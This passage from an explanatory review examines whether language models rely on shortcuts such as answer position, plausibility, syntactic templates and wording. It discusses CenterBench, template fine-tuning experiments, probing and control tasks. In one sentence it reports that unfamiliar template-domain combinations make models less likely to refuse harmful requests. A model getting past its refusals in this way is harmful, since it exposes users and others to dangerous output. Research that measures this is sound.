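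However, the rewording also reverses the task, from finding a noun's property to finding the noun that has a given property. Some models may rely on position because this direction is harder for them. Examples in which the correct noun is sometimes first and sometimes second would help separate the explanations. A model could not copy a consistent position from these examples, so a score still near chance would indicate some other difficulty with the question.

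Newer commercial models seem less likely to copy a position. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) gave versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini three example medical questions, all with B as the correct answer. On test questions where B was wrong, the models chose it only 1–2% of the time. But a model can use plenty of other information to answer a medical question, whereas it can only answer a question about wugs and daxes by keeping the two nouns apart.

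### Because and although

Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, tested whether models can work out a noun's property from a connecting word such as "because" or "although". Their test has 8,880 items with pairs of invented nouns. The researchers balanced the nouns so that a preference for one of them would not help. The last column below shows the answers of a crude rule that ignores the connecting word:

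| Sentence | Are wugs leafy vegetables? | "Love" means yes, "hate" means no |
|---|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | yes | yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | no | no |
| Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | no | yes |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes. | yes | no |

The 17 open models included versions of Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They generally scored above chance on sentences with "because" and similar words, but at chance on those with "although" and the like. Models trained to reason before answering did best, though they too struggled with "although". Neither larger size nor instruction tuning had a clear effect.

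The love-or-hate rule would score 100% on the "because" sentences in the table and 0% on the "although" sentences. Opposite tendencies can cancel here too, so separate scores for "love" and "hate" sentences would help explain the chance-level result.

The "although" sentences also leave slightly more room for doubt. Someone who loves tall buildings may still prefer Austin, which has some, to New York. Brubaker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as being an island.

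### Who did what in nested sentences?

The same problem arises with actions. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a model can use the grammar to work out who chased whom, or rely on the fact that dogs chase cats and cats meow. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test designed to separate the two by comparing plausible sentences with implausible ones such as "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted".

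The researchers made the implausible sentences by taking nouns with distinctive actions and giving each one the verb of the next noun in the sentence, with the last noun getting the verb of the first. The sentences have one to six nested clauses. Each depth has 30 plausible and 30 implausible sentences, with six questions about every noun, for a total of 9,720 questions.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 without it, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They count these as six models. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from around 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6. The effect of plausibility depended heavily on the question. The examples below refer to "The dog that the mailman startled barked". A positive gap means the models did better on plausible sentences. The fifth gap is derived from the other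 published scores.

| Question | Right answer | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| What did the mailman do? | startled the dog | 27.6 |
| Who startled the dog? | the mailman | 15.1 |
| How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 | 5.0 |
| What did the entity that was startled do? | barked | 1.8 |
| What series of events led to the dog's action? | the mailman startling the dog | about 9 |
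| What is the consequence of the mailman's involvement? | the dog barked | −5.6 |

For the first two questions, which ask directly who did what, the gap mostly widened with depth:

| Depth | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7, reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 | −1.1 | −8.3 | 4.3 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 0.6 | 13.9 | 0.6 |
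| 3 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 27.5 | 3.7 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 32.9 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 32.9 | 6.4 | 30.1 | 15.8 | 27.7 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 37.9 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 10.1 | 25.5 | 20.7 |

Reasoning reduced the gap between scores on plausible and implausible sentences in most cases. It nearly closed the gap for Claude, which scored 94.6% on plausible sentences and 91.9% on implausible ones at depth 6.

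Madhusudan and colleagues also report that, without reasoning, the median gap across all questions was 26.8 points for Claude, 22.6 for Gemini and 14.6 for DeepSeek. These figures are hard to reconcile with their tables of scores, which give average gaps of 7.7, 9.8 and 9.1 points. They may have subtracted the median implausible score from the median plausible score, which can give a much larger number than the typical gap.

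### Does the gap show a shortcut?

Madhusudan and colleagues argue that a model that analyzes grammar should do equally well on plausible and implausible sentences, so a gap in performance measures how much a model relies on shortcuts. That requires the sentences to differ only in plausibility, but they also use different words. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, which contain many common verbs such as "saw" and "caught". The implausible sentences contain rarer and longer ones, such as "echolocated", "lane-split past" and "took food orders from". Such verbs make it harder to tell where one ends and the next begins in a row of six or seven, even for a model that relies entirely on grammar.

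Some of these verbs also add nouns, such as "mail" in "delivered mail to", which could affect answers to the question about the number of entities. For one plausible sentence about a lawyer, a judge and a mayor, several reasoning models answered 4 instead of 3 because they counted the lawyer's case as an entity.

Scoring errors may also have contributed to the 27.6-point gap. The researchers checked the automatic scores for the plausible sentences by hand and corrected the errors, but they don't describe doing this for all the implausible ones. About 1% of the scores for plausible sentences were wrong, mostly because correct but incomplete answers to "What did X do?" had been marked incorrect. Even if all these errors involved that question, they would have affected only about 6% of its answers, far less than the gap.

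A fairer comparison would use the same words in both sentences. Madhusudan and colleagues considered keeping the plausible nouns and finding implausible actions for them, but concluded that there were not enough suitable verbs. It is much easier to start from the implausible sentence and move its first noun to the end of the list of nouns:

- Implausible: The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied.
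- Plausible: The airplane that the train that the bicycle pedaled past whistled at taxied.

In the second sentence, the bicycle pedals, the train whistles and the airplane taxis. Both sentences have the same words and the same grammar, so a gap between them would be much better evidence that plausibility matters.

The wrong answers could also be informative, but some have two possible explanations. In the implausible sentence above, the airplane whistled. A model that relies on plausibility would answer "taxied". But "taxied" is also the next verb, so a model that follows the grammar but miscounts by one would give the same answer. The researchers swapped the verbs in a way that creates this overlap for every noun except the first.

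One of their main examples has the same problem. Gemini answered that a bicycle "cycled around" when it had "orbited", but "cycled around" was also the next verb, so Gemini may have miscounted by one. Gemini did write in its reasoning that this answer made sense, which favors the plausibility explanation. The reordered sentences would help test this, because the same miscount there leads to an implausible answer.

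The absence of a gap is also ambiguous. A model could answer "What did the entity that was startled do?" by copying the next verb after "startled", which is always the answer in sentences of this form. This rule doesn't require identifying any of the nouns, and it works equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. The question's gap of only 1.8 points therefore doesn't establish that the model did the grammatical analysis the question seems to require.

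On questions about consequences, the models did better with implausible sentences (20.4%) than with plausible ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models to wrong answers. However, the right answer is "none" whenever the question is about the first noun in the sentence, as in 180 of the 810 consequence questions in each set. Always answering "none" would score 22%, higher than either result. If the models answered "none" slightly more often when a sentence was implausible, that alone could produce the higher score on implausible sentences.

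A widening gap also doesn't prove that models switch from grammar to plausibility as sentences get deeper. Like the fixed preference for plural verbs that Lampinen discusses, a constant bias towards plausible answers would cause few errors when the grammar is easy and many when it is hard. The odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) are less affected by scores close to 100%. On the two who-did-what questions, Claude's odds without reasoning were 6.0 times as high for plausible sentences at depth 1, 1.7 times at depth 2, 5.9 times at depth 4 and 5.6 times at depth 6. The first figure rests on very few errors, but the ratio doesn't increase steadily with depth.

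Results from people could show whether the implausible sentences are harder in general, but the human study was only a pilot with 24 participants. Each participant saw one sentence and answered six questions about one of its nouns. Accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths 1 to 4. Plausible sentences were easier at depths 2 and 4, and implausible ones at depth 3. Madhusudan and colleagues contrast this irregular pattern with the steadier one in the models.

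However, each human score comes from only 18 answers, given by three people about one sentence. Even if all the answers were independent, the standard error would be up to 12 points for one score and 17 for the difference between two. Chance or an unusually difficult sentence could therefore explain the irregular pattern. People also have to hold a nested sentence in memory. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) points out that a model, by contrast, has access to large amounts of earlier text at once.

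### Swapping nouns in ordinary sentences

Two studies from 2026 swap real nouns in simple sentences to test what small models know about objects. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduced Visual Property Swap, which tests whether training on images improves a model's knowledge of words. In a later version of the test, for example, the model should give "A cucumber is green" a higher probability than "A dune is green".

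Lin and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on about 1.1 million words from each of four sources, then trained them further on images paired with text. Chance is 50%:

| Source of the text | BERT, text only (%) | BERT, with images (%) | GPT-2, text only (%) | GPT-2, with images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recordings from infants' head cameras | 64.5 | 64.1 | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| adults' first-person videos | 65.1 | 64.0 | 54.3 | 52.3 |
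| instructional videos | 72.5 | 66.5 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| image captions | 74.4 | 74.6 | 63.2 | 55.1 |

The images helped little or not at all, and sometimes lowered the score. The text made a larger difference, and models trained on captions, which often describe what things look like, did best. BERT could go through its text up to 300 times and GPT-2 only 30 times, so the table is not a fair comparison of the two.

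Noun-swap scores can also reflect how common the nouns are. Unlike COMPS, the noun-swap test compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so a common noun can raise a sentence's probability even if the property doesn't fit it.

*Augustinian BabyLM* deals with this by scoring items in mirrored pairs. If one item compares how well "green" fits a cucumber and a dune, its partner compares them on a property that fits the dune. A model that simply prefers "cucumber" gets one item right and the other wrong, so the preference cancels out.

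This correction changed one of the study's results. With items scored individually, one of the picture-based models beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.1 points when the right answer was a noun with pictures, but trailed it by 4.9 points when such a noun was the foil. The model was favoring those nouns whether or not they fitted the sentence. With items scored by pairs, the difference between the two models was only 0.1 points.

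Over all 7,416 items, the picture-based models still scored 2.2 to 2.9 points higher in three training runs. But nouns with pictures also tend to be common, and after the study adjusted for frequency, pairs with and without such nouns improved by about the same amount (1.2 and 1.0 points). The test therefore doesn't show that the advantage came from the nouns with pictures. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a related set of tests, reports scores separately for rare and common words, which makes frequency effects easier to notice.

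Even with these controls, a model can pass a noun swap in a simple sentence by associating "cucumber" with "green", so the swap tests less than the distractor version of COMPS.

*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) tests categories without familiar word pairs. It trains models on invented sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly", which link entities to properties but never name a category, so the categories exist only as patterns of shared properties. One entity receives a new property, and the test is whether the model extends it to a second entity in the same category that never appeared with that property. As a control, six entities outside the category each receive a new property of their own. A model that favors new properties in general would extend the control properties as well. Unlike Cacioli's novel nouns, the second entity has appeared in training with other properties, so the model has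 the information to work out its category.

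## Do large language models answer from familiar sentence patterns?

Cacioli's models relied heavily on sentence frames, but they were very small and were trained only on an artificial language. Large language models are trained on natural text, which also has recurring patterns. One kind is the syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech that often recurs with different words. "Where is Paris located?" and "How is Paris governed?" share a template: question adverb, verb, name, past participle.

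Researchers find templates by using a program to label each word in a text with its part of speech, then counting the sequences of labels and keeping the most frequent ones. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) reports that 75% of the templates in the output of OLMo, an open language model, also occurred in its pretraining data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. Some of this gap is unavoidable because common English patterns appear in most texts.

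Reusing a pattern does no harm by itself. Shaib and colleagues asked whether models also come to link a template with a subject area, or domain, and then answer from that link instead of from the meaning of the question. Training data contain such a link when a template is much more frequent in one domain than overall. By Bayes' rule,

P(domain | template) = P(template | domain) × P(domain) / P(template)

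Suppose 5% of all questions are about geography, and a template accounts for 10% of geography questions but 1% of all questions. Seeing the template then raises the probability that a question is about geography from 5% to 50%.

Such a link can be a good cue, so researchers again need conflict items, which in this case are prompts where the template and the meaning lead to different answers.

### Five versions of one question

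Shaib and colleagues wrote five versions of each prompt:

| Version | Example | Same template? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | Where is Paris located? | yes | yes |
| synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | yes | yes |
| antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | yes | no |
| disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | yes | no |
| paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | no | yes |

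In one paper's opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The nonsense version keeps the order of adverb, verb, name and participle, so the paper suggests that the model may be responding to this template.

The word "Paris" alone could also lead a model to answer "France", whatever the sentence around it. Shaib and colleagues therefore also moved templates to a different domain. A model that has learned to associate a template with geography might answer "France" when a question about food in Paris uses that template, although the right answer would be something like "croissant". A model that has only memorised the pair Paris–France would answer "France" with any template.

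### Fine-tuning OLMo 2

To control which template went with which domain, Shaib and colleagues built their own training set. They took facts from a Wikipedia-based collection and sorted them by relation, such as country, genre or occupation. They gave each relation one deliberately vague template. All the country facts, for example, had the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The set had 21,606 examples about 10,225 subjects, from 17 relations.

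They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on these sentences, then asked the models to complete them. Some test sentences used the template that belonged to the fact's relation, and others used a template from another relation. The table shows the share of answers that matched the original fact, for the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Template | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
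|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | own | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| 1B | other | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 7B | own | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 7B | other | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 13B | own | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 13B | other | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

With the exact wording, the 1B model's score fell from 0.93 to 0.42 when the template came from another relation. The versions of OLMo 2 without instruction tuning had similar results. The average drop across all six models was 0.51, and larger models did not do reliably better.

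The disfluent column is surprising after the opening example because the models rarely gave the original answer to nonsense sentences, even with the right template. Zewe reports in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, a news article about the study, that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense, but the fine-tuned models did so at most 28% of the time.

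### What did the fine-tuned models learn?

Performance drops a lot with other templates, but the training task almost required this. "Catalonia is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could reasonably end in "Spain", "Barcelona" or "the Catalan language". The model can only identify which relation to complete from the sentence pattern, so it has to link patterns to relations to do well.

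Some of the answers that Shaib and colleagues counted as wrong fit this explanation. Given Catalonia and the template for "instance of" (what kind of thing something is), one model answered "province", but the answer key had "Spain". Catalonia is officially an autonomous community, so "province" is not quite right, but it is the kind of answer that this template had called for throughout training. The result shows that the models learned to treat the template as a question about a relation, but they might still have followed a clearer statement of that relation.

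Researchers could test that with a sentence whose words name the relation, such as "Catalonia is politically considered to be an integral part of", which has the same tags as the country sentence above. If they used this tag sequence for genres in training, a model that followed the template would answer with a genre, and one that followed the words would answer "Spain".

The disfluent scores also cast doubt on whether the template is the cue. The disfluent version of the country sentence, "Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under", has exactly the same tags as the original. If the models chose the relation from the tags alone, they should have done well on disfluent versions, and worse with another relation's template. But they did poorly, and the wrong template didn't lower their scores. The 1B model scored 0.24 with the right template and 0.25 with the wrong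 one, and the two larger models did slightly better with the wrong one. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the models may rely too heavily on sentences being well formed, but that would still mean that they need more than a familiar tag sequence.

Familiar words could explain much of the rest. The paraphrase of the country sentence uses a different template but keeps the phrase "fundamental association": "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and". The 13B model still scored 0.84 on paraphrases.

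The antonym scores are weaker evidence that syntax overrides meaning than they seem. They look like the strongest evidence because they nearly equal the synonym scores, but some of the antonyms don't clearly reverse the meaning. The antonym of the country sentence is "Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", where "lack" and "detachment" largely cancel out. Other antonyms do reverse the meaning, such as "Common ignorance suggests that Paris rarely connects to", but it isn't obvious what a model should write there, since almost any name would make the sentence true.

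Shaib and colleagues also point out that when the 13B model was given another relation's template, its performance fell less on antonyms (by 0.37) than on synonyms (by 0.51). They infer that the model may rely more on syntax when the meaning is unclear. If it did, changing the template should have hurt performance more on antonyms, so the smaller drop suggests the opposite.

### Telling the explanations apart by their scores

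Shaib and colleagues also propose a way to diagnose models whose training they did not control. It compares a model's scores on the different versions, with each template in its usual domain and in another:

| What the model has learned | Exact | Synonym | Antonym and disfluent | In another domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing useful | low | low | low | low |
| the task | high | high | low | the same pattern |
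| entity pairs (Paris–France) | high | high | high | high on all versions |
| exact prompts | high | low | low | not needed |
| a link between words and domain | high | high | low | low |
| a link between template and domain | high | high | high | low |

A model that has learned the task should also do well on paraphrases in both settings. The last two rows differ only on the antonym and disfluent versions, so the test can distinguish these two cases only if those versions remove the original meaning and preserve only the template.

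The fine-tuned OLMo 2 models have high antonym scores, as the template row predicts, but low disfluent scores, as the word row predicts. The word row fits better if many of the antonyms accidentally keep the original meaning.

### GPT-4o and Llama 4

Shaib and colleagues tested existing models using tasks and templates from FlanV2, a public collection of data for training models to follow instructions. One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Another was natural language inference, with the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on either task.

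Nobody outside OpenAI or Meta knows which templates GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick met in training, or with which tasks. The researchers therefore used the models' own answers to sort the prompts. If a model gave the right label with the exact version of a template, they counted that combination of input and template as in-domain. If it gave a wrong label, they counted the combination as cross-domain. They then tested the other four versions:

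| Model and task | Exact version | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tweets | right | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, tweets | wrong | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, inference | right | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, inference | wrong | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

GPT-4o's results on tweets partly fit the explanation that the model links templates to domains. As that explanation predicts, its antonym score is above chance in-domain and falls sharply cross-domain. But its disfluent score stays at 0.50, and if the model relied on the template, that score should have fallen too.

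These scores also seem to be based on very few items. The smallest item counts that could produce all of them are 16 in-domain and 14 cross-domain. With those counts, the 0.33 drop on synonyms has a standard error of about 0.17, so the drop is slightly less than two standard errors.

The tweet task has another weakness. One of the antonym prompts is "How would the attitude of this bulletin not be labeled?", followed by the three labels. If the disfluent prompts also include the tweet and the labels, a model can infer the task from those. Labeling the tweet would then be a sensible response to a garbled instruction, so a score above chance would not be evidence of a shortcut.

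Llama 4's scores on inference hardly change between the two rows. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign of memorised entities. But memorisation should produce high scores on every version, and Llama 4 did much better on synonyms and paraphrases than on antonyms and disfluent prompts. This pattern is closer to the row for a model that has learned the task.

### How sorting by right answers can create a drop

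Sorting prompts by whether the model answered them correctly can produce a drop even if templates and domains are unrelated. Some tweets are easier than others, and the easy ones will be more common in the in-domain group.

Suppose a model labels half of the tweets correctly 90% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, whatever the template. Among the tweets it gets right on the exact version, 69% are easy (0.9/1.3). Among those it gets wrong, 14% are (0.1/0.7). Its expected accuracy on the synonym version is then

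in-domain: 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.4 ≈ 0.75

cross-domain: 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.4 ≈ 0.47

The drop is about 27 points, not far from the 33 points for GPT-4o, although this imaginary model pays no attention to templates. More generally, if the chance of a right answer varies between items with mean μ and variance σ², and the two answers to an item are otherwise independent, the expected drop is

σ² / (μ(1 − μ))

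The effect is zero only if all items are equally difficult. It can be small, as Llama 4's inference scores suggest. It can also be larger than this formula implies, because if a template is confusing, its synonym version is likely to be confusing too.

Researchers could avoid the problem for OLMo 2, whose training data are public, by sorting prompts according to which templates the training data used for each task. For closed models, they could choose templates in advance and compare the same tweet across them. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't have this problem, because Shaib and colleagues decided which template belonged to which relation.

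The researchers acknowledge that their conclusions about GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They also didn't test reasoning models. They report that unfamiliar combinations of template and domain can also make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026), which looked for cases where a superficial feature of a prompt triggers the wrong kind of response. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 responded that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model evidently had the right sum, but something about the question led it to contradict the user.

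Murray and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that repeatedly combines features of earlier successful prompts. Of the 75 prompts it produced for each model, 52% drew an unjustified contradiction from Haiku 4.5, 23% from GPT-5.1, 12% from Gemini 3 and 9% from Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search is designed to find failures, these percentages don't measure error rates in ordinary use. Rewording the prompts made the failures only slightly less common, which suggests that the triggers are usually broader than one exact sequence of words or tags.

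Researchers traced one trigger to the training data of Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose training data is public. About 250 of the training examples contain questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that correct the false assumption. Tülu 3 learned to also reject true assumptions in questions of the same form. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that Franklin did not invent it.

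Questions of this form about true inventions therefore work as conflict items. Murray and colleagues also trained new versions with fewer of the false questions or with more true ones. Both changes made the mistake less common, and all versions still rejected over 90% of the false claims. These results are much better evidence of a learned pattern than a drop in accuracy after sorting, though the pattern includes the word "invent" as well as the grammar.

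Another of their experiments compares Tülu 3 with Qwen2-7B. Tülu 3's training data include tasks in which the model extracts information from a text. These tasks use phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:", and their answers are short, such as "YES". The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the same style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B changed little, so the new style didn't make the questions harder for every model. Tülu 3 did worse because the style made it stop reasoning step by step, which is a different failure from answering with the wrong entity.

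Question patterns can also make false answers harder to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how often training questions about a person's profession used one fixed template. As the link between profession and template grew stronger, most methods for detecting made-up answers became less accurate. One such method uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. It separated true from false answers almost perfectly when there was no link, but did very badly when the link was strong.

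*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that current models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics", because they also represent the hierarchical structure of sentences. A model that represents this structure can still respond to "When did … invent …?" with a habitual denial.

### Mathematics problems in unfamiliar wording

Mathematics problems are useful for studying wording because their answers are easy to check. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested whether models fail on these problems because of unfamiliar syntax. In one example, a dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet, and a woman can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far with a magic gemstone. The task is to find how far outside the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon. A model answered 1,200 feet, the length of the throw with the gemstone. When the problem was reworded in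 simpler sentences, the model gave the correct answer, 200 feet.

The researchers gave five open models with seven or eight billion parameters problems from four collections. For each problem a model got wrong, they found one with similar grammar that it had got right. Another language model then rewrote the failed problem to match the grammar of the successful one. With the rewritten problems, total accuracy rose by 0.5 to 15.5 percentage points.

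However, the researchers reworded only the problems that the models had failed. Any rewording might correct some answers and spoil others, but this test could show only the corrections. A fair test would also reword the problems that the models had solved, and would compare familiar grammar with another kind of rewording. Most failures also remain unexplained, since rewording fixed only about 13% of Gemma's errors and 32% of Llama's on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

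The rewriting model may have made some problems easier in other ways, for example by leaving out distracting details. Williamson and colleagues checked ten rewritten problems by hand and found all ten kept their meaning. But the models had solved all ten after the rewording, so this sample is weak evidence about the rewritten problems in general.

They also report that the problems models got wrong had more complex syntax. Their measure is

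complexity = Σ integration / Σ discourse + (largest storage / number of words) + Σ discourse

Here "integration" counts the content words between a word and the word it depends on grammatically, and "storage" counts the grammatical expectations that are still open, such as a subject waiting for its verb. "Discourse" counts all nouns, names, numbers and verbs. The discourse count grows with every content word and will usually be much larger than the other two, although Williamson and colleagues describe the result as independent of length. On GSM8K, the average score was between 22 and 24 for solved problems and between 25 and 29 for failed ones. Much of that difference may arise because longer problems, with more quantities to keep track of, are harder.

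A larger study found little sign that changing sentence structure alone lowers models' accuracy. *TEMPER* (Dokme, Reichman and Heck, 2026) tested 18 models, from one billion parameters up to frontier scale, on 900 problems rewritten in six emotional tones. The emotional versions kept the same numbers but lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points. Plain paraphrases did not, and rewriting the emotional versions in a neutral tone restored most of the lost accuracy. However, the plain paraphrases may have been about as familiar in style as the originals.

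An average can stay the same while results on individual problems change. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, then asked again with equivalent wording, such as "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0". All nine models judged 43 of the theorems correctly in their original form. At least one rewording changed DeepSeek V3's answer on 5% of these and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 42%. Each theorem had about six rewordings, so an error rate of 9% per rewording would be enough to produce the 42%. On a harder set of 100 theorems, the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, were the most consistent.

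Thomas and Thomas also found that rewordings meant to preserve a problem's meaning often change it. They audited 15 rewordings that replaced connecting phrases such as "if and only if", and 7 did not mean the same as the original. In MathCheck, an existing test of mathematical reasoning, they found four faulty rewordings among 129 groups of problems. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. A model that changes its answer after a faulty rewording may be reading the new wording correctly.

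Results from late 2026 still show some sensitivity to wording. *Magenta* (2026) tests models on reworded problems from that year's AIME, a difficult American school competition. The largest K2-Horizon model's score fell from 90.0% on the original problems to 86.7% on the reworded ones, and a much smaller model's fell from 80% to 70%. If the test used all 30 problems of the competition, these drops equal one problem and three problems, respectively. Both models scored 100% on both versions when they worked with a system that checks their reasoning in the proof checker Lean. The paper notes that changing the numbers would be a stronger test, since it also changes the answers. A model that repeated a remembered answer would then get the problem wrong.

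## Does the model use the entity information found inside it?

The tests so far compare a model's answers with the answers that different rules predict. Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates it layer by layer. If the vectors for "Take the fox" contain the information that a fox is an animal, the model may have a structured representation of the fox. But a structured representation also has to help produce the answer, and vectors can contain information that doesn't affect what the model writes.

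### Probes and their controls

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's vectors. The model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities:

P(label | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the vector, and training sets the weights A and b.

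A probe can score well without finding the property it is supposed to read. If the vector for "dog" only identifies the word "dog", the probe can memorize that this word is usually a noun. More generally, if the vectors preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

A simple control is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and see how far its accuracy falls. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for networks that track whether a count is odd or even. Probes trained on the real labels scored between 99.97% and 100%, while those trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. The high scores therefore don't come only from unbalanced labels or from the probe's ability to fit noise. But if shuffling gives the same word different labels in different sentences, it also removes any link between words and labels that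 a probe could memorize.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control that keeps such a link. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word appeared. If "dog" gets label 17, every "dog" has label 17. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity. The results below are for ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech labels:

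| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one can memorize nearly all the random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

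Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify from it.

That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task's random labels depends only on the probe. A vector that clearly identifies the word makes those labels easier to learn, so low selectivity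 can reflect the vectors as well as the probe.

### Cacioli's probe

Cacioli trained a linear probe on the activations of the largest models to predict which of the ten shape words went with a noun. The probe was right 83–87% of the time at the first layer and 99.2% of the time at the sixth of eight layers. When Cacioli shuffled the labels and retrained the probe 100 times, its accuracy averaged 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

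Cacioli concludes that the models encode the shape that goes with each noun, and not only the noun's identity. Whether the control supports this depends on how the shuffling worked. The probe had 80 items about 32 trained nouns, so most nouns appeared more than once and could be in both the training and the test part of the data. The table shows what two kinds of probe should score if they were:

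| What the probe reads | True labels | Labels shuffled item by item | A random label for each noun | True labels, nouns not used to train the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only which noun it is | high | chance | high | chance |
| a shape signal shared by nouns of the same shape | high | chance | low | high |

Shuffling labels item by item can't distinguish the two, but giving each noun a random label can, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Testing the probe on nouns it wasn't trained on can also distinguish them. Cacioli describes random shuffles of the label assignment, which could mean shuffling by item or by noun.

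The scrambled corpus gives some reason for doubt. The feature that stays constant in that corpus differs from noun to noun, so many nouns have no fixed shape. A probe still reached about 87% accuracy on models trained on it. Unless the probe's labels included colors and textures, much of that accuracy probably came from recognizing the nouns. In that case, the 12-point advantage of the regular models would be better evidence of shape information than the 87-point gap between real and shuffled labels.

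Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone adds one neuron to a language model. Its output is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine, but no later part of the network receives that output. A probe could read gender perfectly from this neuron, although the model would answer every prompt as it did before.

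Cacioli's models chose the right shape word in every forced choice on trained nouns, so some information about the pairs must affect their output. It may not be the information the probe found. Cacioli similarly notes that a model's predictions need not rely on what a linear classifier can read.

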